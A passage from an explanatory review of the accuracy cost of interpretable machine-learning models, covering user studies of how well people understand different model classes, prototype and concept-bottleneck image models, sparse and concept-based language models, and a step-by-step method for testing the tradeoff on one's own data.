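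Post-hoc explanations can also expose faults in black-box models, though it is hard to know how many they miss. Rudin describes a neural network for chest x-rays that relied on the word "portable" in some of the images, which indicates the type of x-ray machine and not anything directly about the patient's lungs. Rudin argues that nobody could have missed the problem with an interpretable model, or even a black box with post-hoc explanations. Zech and colleagues, who built the network, did find the problem using one such explanation, heat maps of the image areas that had influenced the network's output.

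In the FICO data, preparing the inputs mattered more than choosing the model, as Rudin would expect. But the black boxes also benefited from the brackets, so the result supports careful data preparation, not specifically a readable final model. A factory case from IBM is closer to what Rudin has in mind. Arya and colleagues used a neural network to improve a small decision tree that predicts the quality of computer chips. Engineers saw from the tree which pressures and acid concentrations mattered, and controlled some of them more tightly. The number of silicon wafers within specification rose by 1.3%, though this was a gain in the manufacturing process and not in the model's predictions.

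Together, the lending and admissions studies make it doubtful that repeated debugging always closes the accuracy gap, as a strong version of Rudin's argument holds. Lenders have had decades to find faults in their credit bureau data and logistic regression models, yet XGBoost still outperformed logistic regression. In the Danish study, the richer data helped only the model that was hardest to read. Neither study refutes Rudin, because neither tested a strong readable alternative.

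A direct test would give two groups of analysts the same raw data, with known errors planted in it, and the same number of hours. One group would use interpretable models, and the other would use black boxes with post-hoc explanations. The argument would be much weaker if the second group found as many errors and its final system did as well on new, correctly recorded cases. It would also be weaker if skilled teams kept ending up with interpretable models that were clearly less accurate, even after several rounds of repair, in the high-stakes fields where Rudin has yet to see a need for a black box.

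One of Rudin's policy proposals would help to collect that second kind of evidence. It would require any organisation that introduces a black box for a high-stakes decision to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem.

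## Do people understand the models in the order the picture shows?

In the comparisons so far, researchers decided in advance which models counted as interpretable, usually by class. Claim (b) ranks all five classes, from linear models (easiest to understand) to deep networks (hardest). To test that ranking, researchers have to watch people use the models. Several groups have done so, and their results disagree partly because they measured different things. Some asked people to rate explanations, others asked them to predict a model's output, and one group also checked whether people noticed when the model was badly wrong.

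### Size and inputs matter as much as class

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objects to ranking models by class. Lipton argues that none of linear models, rule lists or decision trees are "intrinsically interpretable", because any of them can grow too large to follow. Lipton also separates two kinds of understanding, and a model can allow either one without the other. A person can follow a whole model if they can work through every step from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. They can understand its parts if each input, parameter and step means something on its own.

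A decision tree with six leaves contains five questions, and a reader can quickly understand the whole tree. A tree with 500 leaves contains 499 questions and would fill many pages, but if it is balanced, a single prediction uses at most nine of them. A doctor could check one patient's result in a minute or two but could not say how the tree treats patients in general. For this reason, Lipton distinguishes the total size of a model from the work needed for one prediction.

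The more inputs a linear model has, the more calculation each prediction takes. With five inputs, a prediction takes five multiplications and some addition. With 10,000 inputs, it takes about 14 hours at five seconds per multiplication. The modest neural network described at the start, with 4,481 adjustable numbers, needs only 4,352 multiplications, so a person with a calculator would finish it first. The linear model's one remaining advantage is that its parts have meanings. Anyone can look up its weight for age, but no number in the network has a meaning like that.

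Even a single weight can mislead. Lipton's example is a model of flu risk with a column for vaccination. Old people and people with weak immune systems may be more likely both to get the vaccine and to catch flu. If the table has no columns for age or immune problems, the weight for vaccination may be positive, as though the vaccine caused flu. Adding those columns can make it negative. A reader therefore has to know which other columns are in the model to interpret any one weight.

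Lipton accepts the usual ranking of linear models above deep networks in one respect. Training a linear model provably leads to a single best solution, and there is no such guarantee for deep networks. But this guarantee is only about training and doesn't help anyone understand the resulting model.

Arrieta and others, whose survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* includes the downward slope, agree that whether a person can follow a whole model depends largely on its complexity. Distinguishing the whole from its parts is especially useful for the newer models. Billa and colleagues point out in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that some computationally complex models remain readable in parts because they keep the effects of different inputs separate. For example, a doctor can study the curve for age in a GAM with 30 curves, even though nobody can keep all 30 in mind at once.

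An experiment on apartment prices shows how much the number of inputs matters within one model class. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 1,250 people online and asked most of them to guess what a model would predict for 12 apartments in New York. The rest priced the apartments without a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model was a linear regression, with two inputs for some participants and eight for others. The researchers showed the weights to half of each group and hid them from the other half. Ten of the 12 apartments were ordinary, and for those the two versions gave the same predictions after rounding.

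People who could see the two weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, were the best at guessing the model's output. People who could see all eight weights were the worst, behind those who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 people, in which prices were closer to the US average, gave the same result. The easiest and hardest models to predict were both fully visible linear regressions, so linear models can't all share one position on the horizontal axis.

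Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, propose a measure of size that works across model classes, the number of arithmetic and logical operations a program performs for one prediction. In one of their example trees, a case that ends after five questions takes 17 operations and a case that ends after ten takes 32. In their experiment with 1,000 people, participants became slower and less accurate as the number of operations increased. Slack and colleagues also describe six earlier experiments by Lage and others, with 900 people in total, in which more complex sets of rules slowed readers down but didn't clearly make them less accurate.

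### What people say they understand

Herm and colleagues tried to measure the curve. They fitted all five classes to two medical datasets, the heart disease table from the UCI archive and a set of 3,762 brain scans, some of which showed a tumour. For each model, medical students saw a patient's data, a picture of whatever explanation that kind of model naturally provides, and a short description. They rated the explanation from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high), without knowing how accurate the model was. The final samples were 100 students for the heart data and 101 for the scans.

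| Model class | Heart data, accuracy | Heart data, median rating | Brain scans, accuracy | Brain scans, median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

The ratings fall into three groups rather than along a curve. The students rated trees and forests highest, linear regression and support vector machines in the middle, and the network lowest. The differences between groups were statistically significant on both datasets. The conventional ordering is right about the network, but it ranks linear models as the easiest to understand, while the students rated them below trees. It also ranks ensembles as the second hardest, while the students rated the forest second best. A 2021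 study of four datasets by the same team (Wanner, Herm and colleagues) had already found a much less gradual tradeoff than the usual picture suggests.

The forest's high rating probably comes from the study's design. Each forest had 100 trees, but the students saw only some of them, and Herm and colleagues suspect that this is why the forest did almost as well as the single tree. Someone can understand the trees they are shown and still be unable to predict the combined vote of all 100.

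The network's low rating has a similar problem, because the network came with no explanation. In a follow-up by Herm and colleagues, 98 people rated the same brain-scan network with and without post-hoc explanations. The median rating was 2 without an explanation, 3 with a map of the areas that generally matter to the network, and 6 with either a highlight of the area behind the particular prediction or examples of similar scans. With either of the last two, the network was rated higher than the decision tree had been on the same scans, though by different people. The follow-up tested which explanations people prefer, not whether the explanations describe the network correctly. A medical student would probably like a highlight over the tumour even if the network's prediction was based on another part of the scan.

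The tree for the brain scans is the clearest sign that the students were rating the format. Each scan has 50,176 pixels, and a tree that works on pixels uses tests like "Is pixel 30,112 brighter than 0.4?", which give a doctor no useful information. Herm and colleagues therefore expected no class to be rated above another on the scans. The students again rated the tree and the forest highest, apparently because a flow chart looks like an explanation even when its tests are meaningless.

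The accuracy figures for linear regression are also doubtful. The scans include 2,079 without a tumour and 1,683 with one, so a program that always answers "no tumour" is right about 55% of the time. Linear regression was right only 44% of the time, and reversing all its answers would have raised its accuracy to about 56%. This result is more likely to reflect a failed fit than to be a fair example of what the model class can do. On the heart data, linear regression differed significantly from the other four models, which did not differ significantly from one another. Without linear regression, the heart data would show no significant accuracy ranking.

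Herm and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceptions, not understanding or task performance. Perceived and actual understanding can differ widely. Rosenberger and colleagues, whose 92 versions of a bicycle-rental EBM were described earlier, showed such models to 108 people with management experience. Each participant wrote five business insights based on the graphs, and the researchers scored each insight from 0 to 6 for its specificity, its use of context and the number of variables it combined. The average score was below 2, yet in a later survey the participants rated the models' usefulness at almost 6 out of 7.

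The two numbers show that a high rating is poor evidence of how much someone has learned from a model. But the low score doesn't show that people misread the graphs. Most insights only described the plots, and one such as "Busiest on Friday and Saturday" may be a correct reading and still earn few points.

The same experiment casts doubt on whether even one kind of model has a fixed place on the axis. For 53 of the participants, software used each person's ratings to pick the version of the model that suited them best, and it picked 44 different versions. Only some people wanted heat maps for pairs of inputs. However, receiving a personal version did not significantly change the quality of the insights or people's final ratings of the model.

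### What people can work out

Slack and colleagues tested understanding directly by having people run the models by hand. They created artificial datasets simple enough for a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network to classify every test case correctly, so differences in accuracy could not affect the comparison. Participants saw the tree as a flow chart. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results. They then had to say what the model's output would be if one input changed slightly.

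People did best with trees, followed by logistic regression and then neural networks. This result is the best support for the lower end of the conventional ordering because it is based on correct answers rather than opinions. The medical students also put trees ahead of linear models.

The networks had only three units in each inner layer but still required much more arithmetic. For two inputs, one of the network worksheets has 18 multiplications, compared with two for logistic regression. The experiment therefore mainly measures how much calculation people can do without a mistake. That matters to a defence lawyer who wants to confirm a client's risk score, the use Slack and colleagues have in mind. But a person could complete the network's worksheet correctly and still not know why the answer was yes.

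Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, recruited participants who knew the subject, 168 who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. The models for the school workers predicted whether a Portuguese secondary-school student would fail the final year, and the models for the real estate workers predicted whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

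Each participant used one of two black boxes and one of two interpretable systems. The black boxes were a random forest alone and a random forest with SHAP explanations. The interpretable systems were a linear regression with its formula and a decision tree with its diagram. For each system, the participant had to predict its output for one student or house, and then name the input that affected its outputs most overall.

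Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models on either task, in either field. In the education group, for example, participants named the right input in 147 of 160 cases with a black box and in 137 of 160 with an interpretable model. The researchers conclude that black boxes may be as explainable as interpretable models, or more so.

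However, even the "black boxes" in this study came with a post-hoc explanation. Every system, including the forest without SHAP, had an overview of how important each input was, and the forest's data table used darker shading for the more important rows. A participant could name the most important input by picking the darkest row. The experiment therefore compared explained forests with explained trees and regressions, and it can't show how well people understand a forest from its structure alone.

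Combining models into two categories also hid large differences within them. In the education group, 94% of those who saw the linear regression correctly named the most important input, compared with 78% of those who saw the tree. Many people assumed that the most important input must be the one at the top of the tree or one at the bottom. In the housing group, 76 people answered about the tree, and the three most common inputs were chosen by 30, 24 and 20 of them, whereas 71 of the 84 people who saw the regression chose the same input. On the other task, predicting a model's output, participants in the housing group did significantly better with the tree than with the regression or the forest without SHAP.

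Bell and colleagues' statistical tests show that participants in both fields found the interpretable systems significantly more confusing, and that the real estate group also felt they understood those systems less. Yet their summary reports no difference on any of their four measures, two of which were questionnaires. One explanation they offer for the confusion is that the formula or diagram that came with the interpretable systems overloaded people with information.

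In both fields, the best black box and the best interpretable model differed by less than 0.01 in accuracy, measured as the share of correct predictions. But tax assessors can visit only a quarter of the houses, so Bell and colleagues also measured what share of the houses in each model's top-ranked quarter were expensive. On this measure, the best black box scored 0.85 and the best interpretable model 0.78.

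XGBoost produced that gap of 0.07, but participants weren't shown that model. They saw the random forest, which scored 0.78, the same as the decision tree. The study therefore doesn't show that any single black box was both more accurate for the assessors and at least as easy to anticipate. The gap may also be overstated. If every model picks the same number of houses, the one whose picks include a greater number of expensive houses must also find a larger share of all the expensive ones. But XGBoost and the random forest both found 77% of them, and the best interpretable models found 74%, which suggests a gap closer to 0.03.

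A more recent experiment may explain why studies disagree about trees and linear models. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 340 people predict the output of a small neural network with six inputs. They gave participants a simplified version of the network as linear weights, a decision tree or a mixture of both. Weights helped most when the network predicted wine quality, where the inputs had roughly linear effects, while the tree helped most when the network classified mushrooms, where the effects were nonlinear.

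People were also significantly less accurate when they had to recall a tree's rules than when they could look at them, but recalling weights did not have this disadvantage. This could matter for a nurse or a police officer who has to apply a model without a screen. However, the stand-ins were explanations of a network, so a person can follow one perfectly and still predict the network's output wrongly wherever the two differ.

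The conventional ordering makes linear models easier to understand than trees. Few of these results agree with it.

| Experiment | What people did | Which was easier |
|---|---|---|
| Herm and colleagues | rated an explanation | tree |
| Slack and colleagues | calculated the output by hand | tree |
| Bell and colleagues, housing | anticipated the output | tree |
| Bell and colleagues, both fields | named the most important input | linear model |
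| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | predicted a network's output from a stand-in | depended on the data |

There is less evidence for the other positions in the ordering. Only Herm and colleagues tested support vector machines, and only through ratings. None of these experiments asked people to follow a complete forest, so the low position of ensembles still depends on Breiman's argument that nobody could trace the votes of 100 trees. That argument is convincing without an experiment, but it applies only to following the whole model. Bell's participants had little trouble with a forest when they saw a summary of the inputs beside it.

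### Predicting an output and checking the reasoning

Most of these tasks test whether a person knows what a model will do, but many people who want interpretable models want to find out whether the model is doing something wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested this and found that transparency made people worse at it.

The last test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price included $700,000 for the two extra ones, far too much for a small apartment. Participants saw this price and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the model's weights, and so could have spotted the problem, corrected the price less than those who couldn't. The second experiment found the same result.

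In a third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that showing the weights had distracted people from the odd apartment, and they tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people. Without a warning, those who saw the weights again did worse. When a message pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of rooms, the two groups did about equally well. The harm therefore seems to come from how and when people see the weights, and a designer could avoid it, for instance by hiding the weights until the user asks for them.

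Transparency didn't help with ordinary apartments either. People followed the visible two-input model no more closely than the hidden eight-input one, although they would have made better estimates on average by copying the model.

Defenders of interpretable models can reply that such experiments test the wrong thing. Rudin argues that an interpretable model's explanation is faithful to what the model computes, while a separate explanation of a black box may be unreliable. Bell and colleagues compare their participants to people who know what a television does without knowing how it produces the picture. That kind of understanding is enough for a teacher who wants to anticipate which students the system will flag, but not for a school that has to decide whether the system flags them for acceptable reasons.

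In the pneumonia case, a doctor might learn from experience that the model rates patients with asthma as low-risk. The doctor would then predict its output correctly every time and get full marks on a test like Bell's, but the model would still be dangerous. To object to it, the doctor has to notice the asthma term and know why it is wrong. Scores for predicting outputs don't measure whether the doctor can do this.

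Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues supply some evidence for this reply. They came up with the apartment with three bathrooms after seeing from their model's weights that it would overvalue bathrooms, and they write that finding such a case would have been harder with a black box. The weights that distracted the participants therefore helped the researchers, who had time, training and a reason to look for faults. The participants were members of the public who were seeing the model for the first time and had a price to estimate. Bell's participants, similarly, spent about ten minutes on the whole survey.

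But the reply establishes only that people can check a readable model's reasoning, and the apartment experiments show that they may not. It also applies only to models that someone can read, so Lipton's point about size still matters.

Tasks closer to checking a model also seem harder. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked people to change one input so that the network's answer would change, which a rejected applicant might want to know how to do. People did worse at this than at predicting the answer, whether they had weights or rules. None of these experiments asked trained analysts to find a known flaw in a model's reasoning, so they don't show whether analysts would find more faults in a small tree than in a well-explained forest.

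## Does the ordering hold for images, text and language models?

A doctor can dispute a decision tree's rule about patients over 64, because age means the same thing in every row of a table. A pixel's meaning varies between images, so pixel 30,112 may show the tip of a beak in one photograph and sky in the next, and even a slight camera movement shifts the beak to other pixels. In Herm and colleagues' study, the decision tree for brain scans had this weakness and was over 30 percentage points less accurate than the neural network.

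Images also have far more inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, three for each pixel. A linear model that chooses among 200 bird species needs a weight for every combination of input and species, about 30 million. A GAM would have about 11 billion possible pair terms.

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, attribute the difference to how the inputs are arranged. The columns of a table can be reordered without losing information, whereas neighbouring pixels are related, as are neighbouring words. Linear models and trees ignore this arrangement, so scrambling the pixels of every photograph in the same way would not change a tree's accuracy. Networks designed for images apply the same small set of weights at every position, which helps them recognise a beak wherever it appears.

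Text is a milder case because words have meaning on their own. In a linear model that classifies film reviews by counting words, a positive weight for "excellent" is easy to interpret. But the model ignores word order, so it gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. A language model needs word order to predict the next word of a sentence.

Deep networks do well on images and text because their early layers learn to turn pixels or words into features. The last step is typically a linear model applied to those features. As with engineered columns in a table, a person can follow that step only if the features mean something, and often they don't. Networks tend to represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

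On raw pixels, linear models and trees are less accurate than networks, as the conventional ordering predicts, but contrary to that ordering, they are not readable. Most attempts at a readable model for images or text therefore start from a deep network and try to make its features readable.

### Comparing a bird with examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. Cynthia Rudin is one of the authors. An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and summarises each patch as a list of numbers. ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, and each prototype is a list of the same kind. For each prototype, it finds the closest patch in the new photograph and converts the distance *d* into a similarity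 score:

$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here *ε* is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities. In one example, a red-bellied woodpecker's head scored 6.5 against a stored head of that species, and its wing scored 4.4 against a stored wing. Both scores counted towards the correct answer.

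During training, the software first adjusts the network so that each training photograph has a patch close to a prototype of its own species and its patches are far from the prototypes of other species. It then replaces every prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that the user can look at it. Finally, it refits the weights of the last layer.

Chen and colleagues added prototypes to six standard networks and measured the percentage of cropped bird photographs that each network classified correctly with and without the prototypes.

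| Underlying network | Without prototypes | With prototypes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | +2.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | −0.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | −2.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | −3.1 |

Adding prototypes raised accuracy for the two weakest networks and lowered it for the other four. Across all six, the best version with prototypes scored 80.2%, 2.1 points below the best version without them (82.3%).

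Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, which Chen and colleagues describe as on par with some of the best deep models. But this compares three combined networks with single networks, and the user has 6,000 prototypes to consider instead of 2,000. On uncropped photographs, the combined model scored 80.8%, almost six points below the best network in their comparison.

The more serious objection is that the similarities come from layers that nobody can read, even though the weighted sum at the end is easy to follow. A user can see that the model matched one head to another, but not whether it did so because of colour, shape or lighting. The patches are also less separate than they look, because the earlier layers mix in information from surrounding parts of the image.

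Several later designs address these problems. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) describes variants that let prototypes vary in size and position. *This looks like what?* (2025), a paper on the open problems of such models, cites methods that explain individual prototypes, show several images for each one, or arrange them in a decision tree. A 2026 method called PRISM extends the approach to language models, building each prediction from a small mixture of prototypes.

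### Passing through named concepts

In 2020, Koh and colleagues proposed a different design, the concept bottleneck model. One part of the network scores concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the shape of its bill. A second part, usually a weighted sum, predicts the species from those scores alone. A user who sees that the model has scored the bill's shape wrongly can correct that score and get a new prediction.

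The original method needs people to label the concepts in every training image. Recent versions instead use a language model to list relevant phrases and a vision-language model, which compares images with text, to score how well each phrase fits each image.

Critics found that the scores can contain information beyond the features they are named after, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a model gives "red wing" a score of 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for another with equally red wings. The second part of the model can use the 0.03 difference to tell the species apart, although the difference has nothing to do with redness. A user who reads "red wing" then won't learn the real reason for the prediction.

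Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe an extreme form of the problem. In many recent versions, both parts of the model are linear. If *x* is the list of features from the image network, *W_c* turns features into concept scores and *W_f* turns scores into a prediction, then

$$W_f\,(W_c\,x) = (W_f W_c)\,x$$

and the two steps collapse into a single linear model on the features. Suppose there are two features, *a* and *b*, and the concept scores are *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. A classifier that needs only *a* can add the two scores and halve the result, whatever names the concepts have. Tapli and colleagues tested this by replacing the concepts with random strings of letters and with terms from Roman law. The linear models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object.

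Inserting a non-linear step between the features and the concepts makes the model's accuracy depend on the concept names. With irrelevant concepts, the repaired model's accuracy fell by about 25 points. With relevant ones, it was 82.3%, or 85.5% when the model also learned to imitate an unrestricted classifier. That classifier, a linear model applied directly to the same features, scored 91.3%. On Places365, a harder set of scene photographs, the repaired model reached 35.4% and the unrestricted classifier 47.3%.

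Much of the gap on ImageNet100 came from the vision-language model that scored the concepts. Using a better one with the same image network raised the bottleneck's accuracy to 90.1%. With a stronger image network as well, the bottleneck scored 96.1% and the unrestricted classifier 96.6%, which narrowed the gap from 1.2 points to 0.4. The relative difference in mistakes hardly changed, since the bottleneck made 14% more than the unrestricted classifier with the weaker network and 12% more with the stronger one. Tapli and colleagues add that researchers still need to check models trained by imitation for leakage, so some of the recovered accuracy may not come from the concepts.

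*AnyBottle* (2026) reports even smaller losses. Its concept model matched the black box it learned from on most of six image datasets, beat it on photographs of flowers, and came within two points on dogs and skin lesions, all with far fewer concepts than earlier methods. Researchers are still studying how much of such accuracy comes from the concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines this for the bird photographs that ProtoPNet used.

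### Language models with few connections

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Its training loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make such models interpretable by removing nearly all their connections.

Researchers trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept started at 100% and fell over the first half of training, reaching about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections has less opportunity to take part in many unrelated computations.

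To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searches for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that can reach a loss of 0.15 with every other component frozen at its average value. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The interpretability score is the number of connections in the circuit, averaged over the tasks, and a lower score counts as more interpretable.

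At the same training loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models. The researchers could draw the whole nine-connection circuit for the quotation-mark task. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and a later component copies that information to the place where the quotation has to close.

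Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and lead the model to close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did similarly capable dense models. This is better evidence of understanding than a low connection count, because the researchers used the circuit to predict an error they had not yet seen.

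The score measures a circuit's size, and nobody has tested whether readers find these circuits easier to understand, though Slack and colleagues' participants did make more mistakes as the number of operations grew. The tasks are very simple, and the researchers spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits by hand, even though they had chosen ones that looked simple.

Gao and colleagues found a trade-off between interpretability and capability. In a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but increased the training loss. The trade-off improved with size. When they made the model wider and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, the circuits got smaller and the loss fell. A wider model has more possible places for those weights, and each neuron has fewer connections on average.

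The improvement has not extended to large models. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar capability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and lose most of their speed on scattered ones. The researchers doubt that such models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

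Later work supports the claim that sparsity helps interpretability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

### Cheaper designs

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, leave the weights dense and restrict the model's activations instead. At each layer, their ParityTransformer must express its internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Storing and loading such a dictionary would normally be impractical, so a formula computes each feature's direction from its index number when it is used.

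Mack and colleagues' larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached a loss of 2.81 after training on 20 billion tokens. A dense model reached 2.83 after 3 billion. Counting the extra computation per token, they estimate that their model needs 8 to 14 times as much compute to train to a similar level. The larger model did at least as well as the dense model on their standard capability tests, so they see no obvious limit on the design's capability at this size. Extra training terms meant to make the features more selective raised the loss slightly, to 2.84.

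The largest of these models is Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck with 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). Just before the output, it splits its internal state into three parts: a combination of named concepts from a library of over 33,000, a combination of unnamed concepts it learned by itself, and a remainder. The score for each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. Each prediction uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

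Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 89% of the final model's output, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 1 unit to a score, unnamed concepts 7 and the remainder 1, the figure would also be 89%, but only 11% of the score would come from concepts with names a reader could check. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the remainder, so that everything had to pass through concepts, but they kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

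Madsen and colleagues estimated how much the concept layer affects performance by training smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the layer causes a small, fixed shift in the scaling exponents, which describe how fast loss falls as computing power grows. The effect of such a shift grows with scale, so it is not a fixed reduction in capability. Here the shift favours the concept models, whose loss fell faster. Madsen and colleagues attribute much of this to a handicap that fades as the concept layer's share of the parameters falls, from about 89% in a model of 10 million parameters to only 4% in Steerling-8B. The results suggest that the layer's relative disadvantage shrinks with scale, but they don't establish how much of it remains at 8 billion parameters.

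Comparisons with other models can't settle that either. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, against a mean of 45.4% for five such models. The other models had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing, and Steerling's training data had little mathematics or code, so interpretability doesn't explain some of the gap. Even so, the team's description of the result as "competitive" fits the first comparison better than the second.

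### Explaining a network after training

All of these designs require a new model. Other researchers analyse an existing one, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People, or another language model, then label each feature from the texts that activate it. One team reported up to 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from 2024.

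Such tools undermine the idea that a network has a fixed place on DARPA's explainability axis. They can move it to the right without changing its weights or, therefore, its accuracy.

How far a language model moves in the ordering depends on how complete and faithful the analysis of it is. Reviewing earlier work, Gao and colleagues note that one method based on sparse autoencoders needed circuits with thousands of components and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. A newer method gives clearer diagrams for commercial models, but it covers only one prompt at a time and doesn't fully explain why the model attends to particular earlier words. Follow-up work has made only partial progress on explaining this.

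Faithfulness is the harder problem, because a sparse autoencoder may find patterns that exist in the training text, or that reflect its own design, but that the network doesn't use. Mack and colleagues point out that different autoencoders can score alike on tests of whether a feature matches a concept but behave differently when researchers alter the features. Being able to control a model doesn't show that an explanation of it is faithful either. Seet and colleagues observe that researchers can predictably shift a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal state, without understanding the mechanism behind the change.

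Language models can also write out their reasoning, which is probably the easiest kind of explanation to read. Madsen and colleagues warn, however, that a plausible chain of reasoning may have no connection to the computation that produced the answer.

Gao and colleagues have tried to combine the two approaches. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between their internal states at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task, and they call the results preliminary.

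### How the cost compares with tabular data

On tabular data, a good GAM is perhaps two to four percentage points less accurate than the best tabular foundation models on a typical classification task, but every step of it can be inspected. The accuracy loss on images can look similar or smaller, but no model discussed here both classifies photographs accurately and is readable from the pixels up. In ProtoPNet and concept bottleneck models, a black box produces the similarities or concept scores, and only the last step is readable.

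For language models, researchers have mostly measured how much extra computing an interpretable design needs. Madsen and colleagues fitted a curve to ordinary language models on which loss is proportional to computing raised to the power −0.06, and this allows a rough conversion from computing to loss. For a developer with a fixed amount of computing, a design that needs 8 to 14 times as much as an ordinary model would have a loss about 13% to 17% higher. At 100 to 1,000 times, the loss would be 32% to 51% higher. On tabular data the extra computing is trivial, since an EBM takes seconds or minutes to train.

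Whether the penalty for interpretability is shrinking depends on the type of data. On tabular data, the gap has probably widened since 2022, because foundation models have improved faster than GAMs. On images, the best concept bottlenecks now come within a point or two of their black-box counterparts on several datasets, but part of their earlier apparent success was due to leakage, and the gap on Places365 is still 12 points. For language models, the estimated penalty fell from 100–1,000 times in November 2025 to 8–14 times in July 2026, but the two figures are for different kinds of model. Gao and colleagues' models have circuits that a person can trace connection by connection, while the ParityTransformer has readable features joined by dense weights.

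## How can one test for a tradeoff on a particular problem?

An organisation can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model if it compares models directly on its own data, provided the analyst settles several things before seeing any results. Averages over many datasets can't show this loss, especially if most gaps are small and a few are huge.

In an invented example, a city can inspect about 2,500 of its 10,000 old buildings next year and wants a model that ranks them by risk. It has records of 7,000 random inspections, 1,000 of them from last year, and 42% of the inspected buildings had serious faults. The city is choosing between gradient-boosted trees and an EBM, whose curves inspectors could show to owners.

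### Step 1: State the decision and its measure

The measure of accuracy should depend on how people will use the predictions. If the city knows it will inspect exactly 2,500 buildings, it should use precision, the share of selected buildings that have faults. If the number depends on an unapproved budget, the whole ranking matters and AUC is a reasonable choice. The city's budget is still open, so it picks AUC and keeps precision as a second measure.

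Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises researchers to choose one primary measure before the experiment and to report the secondary ones even when the results are unflattering. Otherwise an analyst can usually find a measure that favours the preferred model. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 datasets using six common measures. The winner depended on the measure for 31 of the datasets.

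### Step 2: Set the smallest difference that would change the choice

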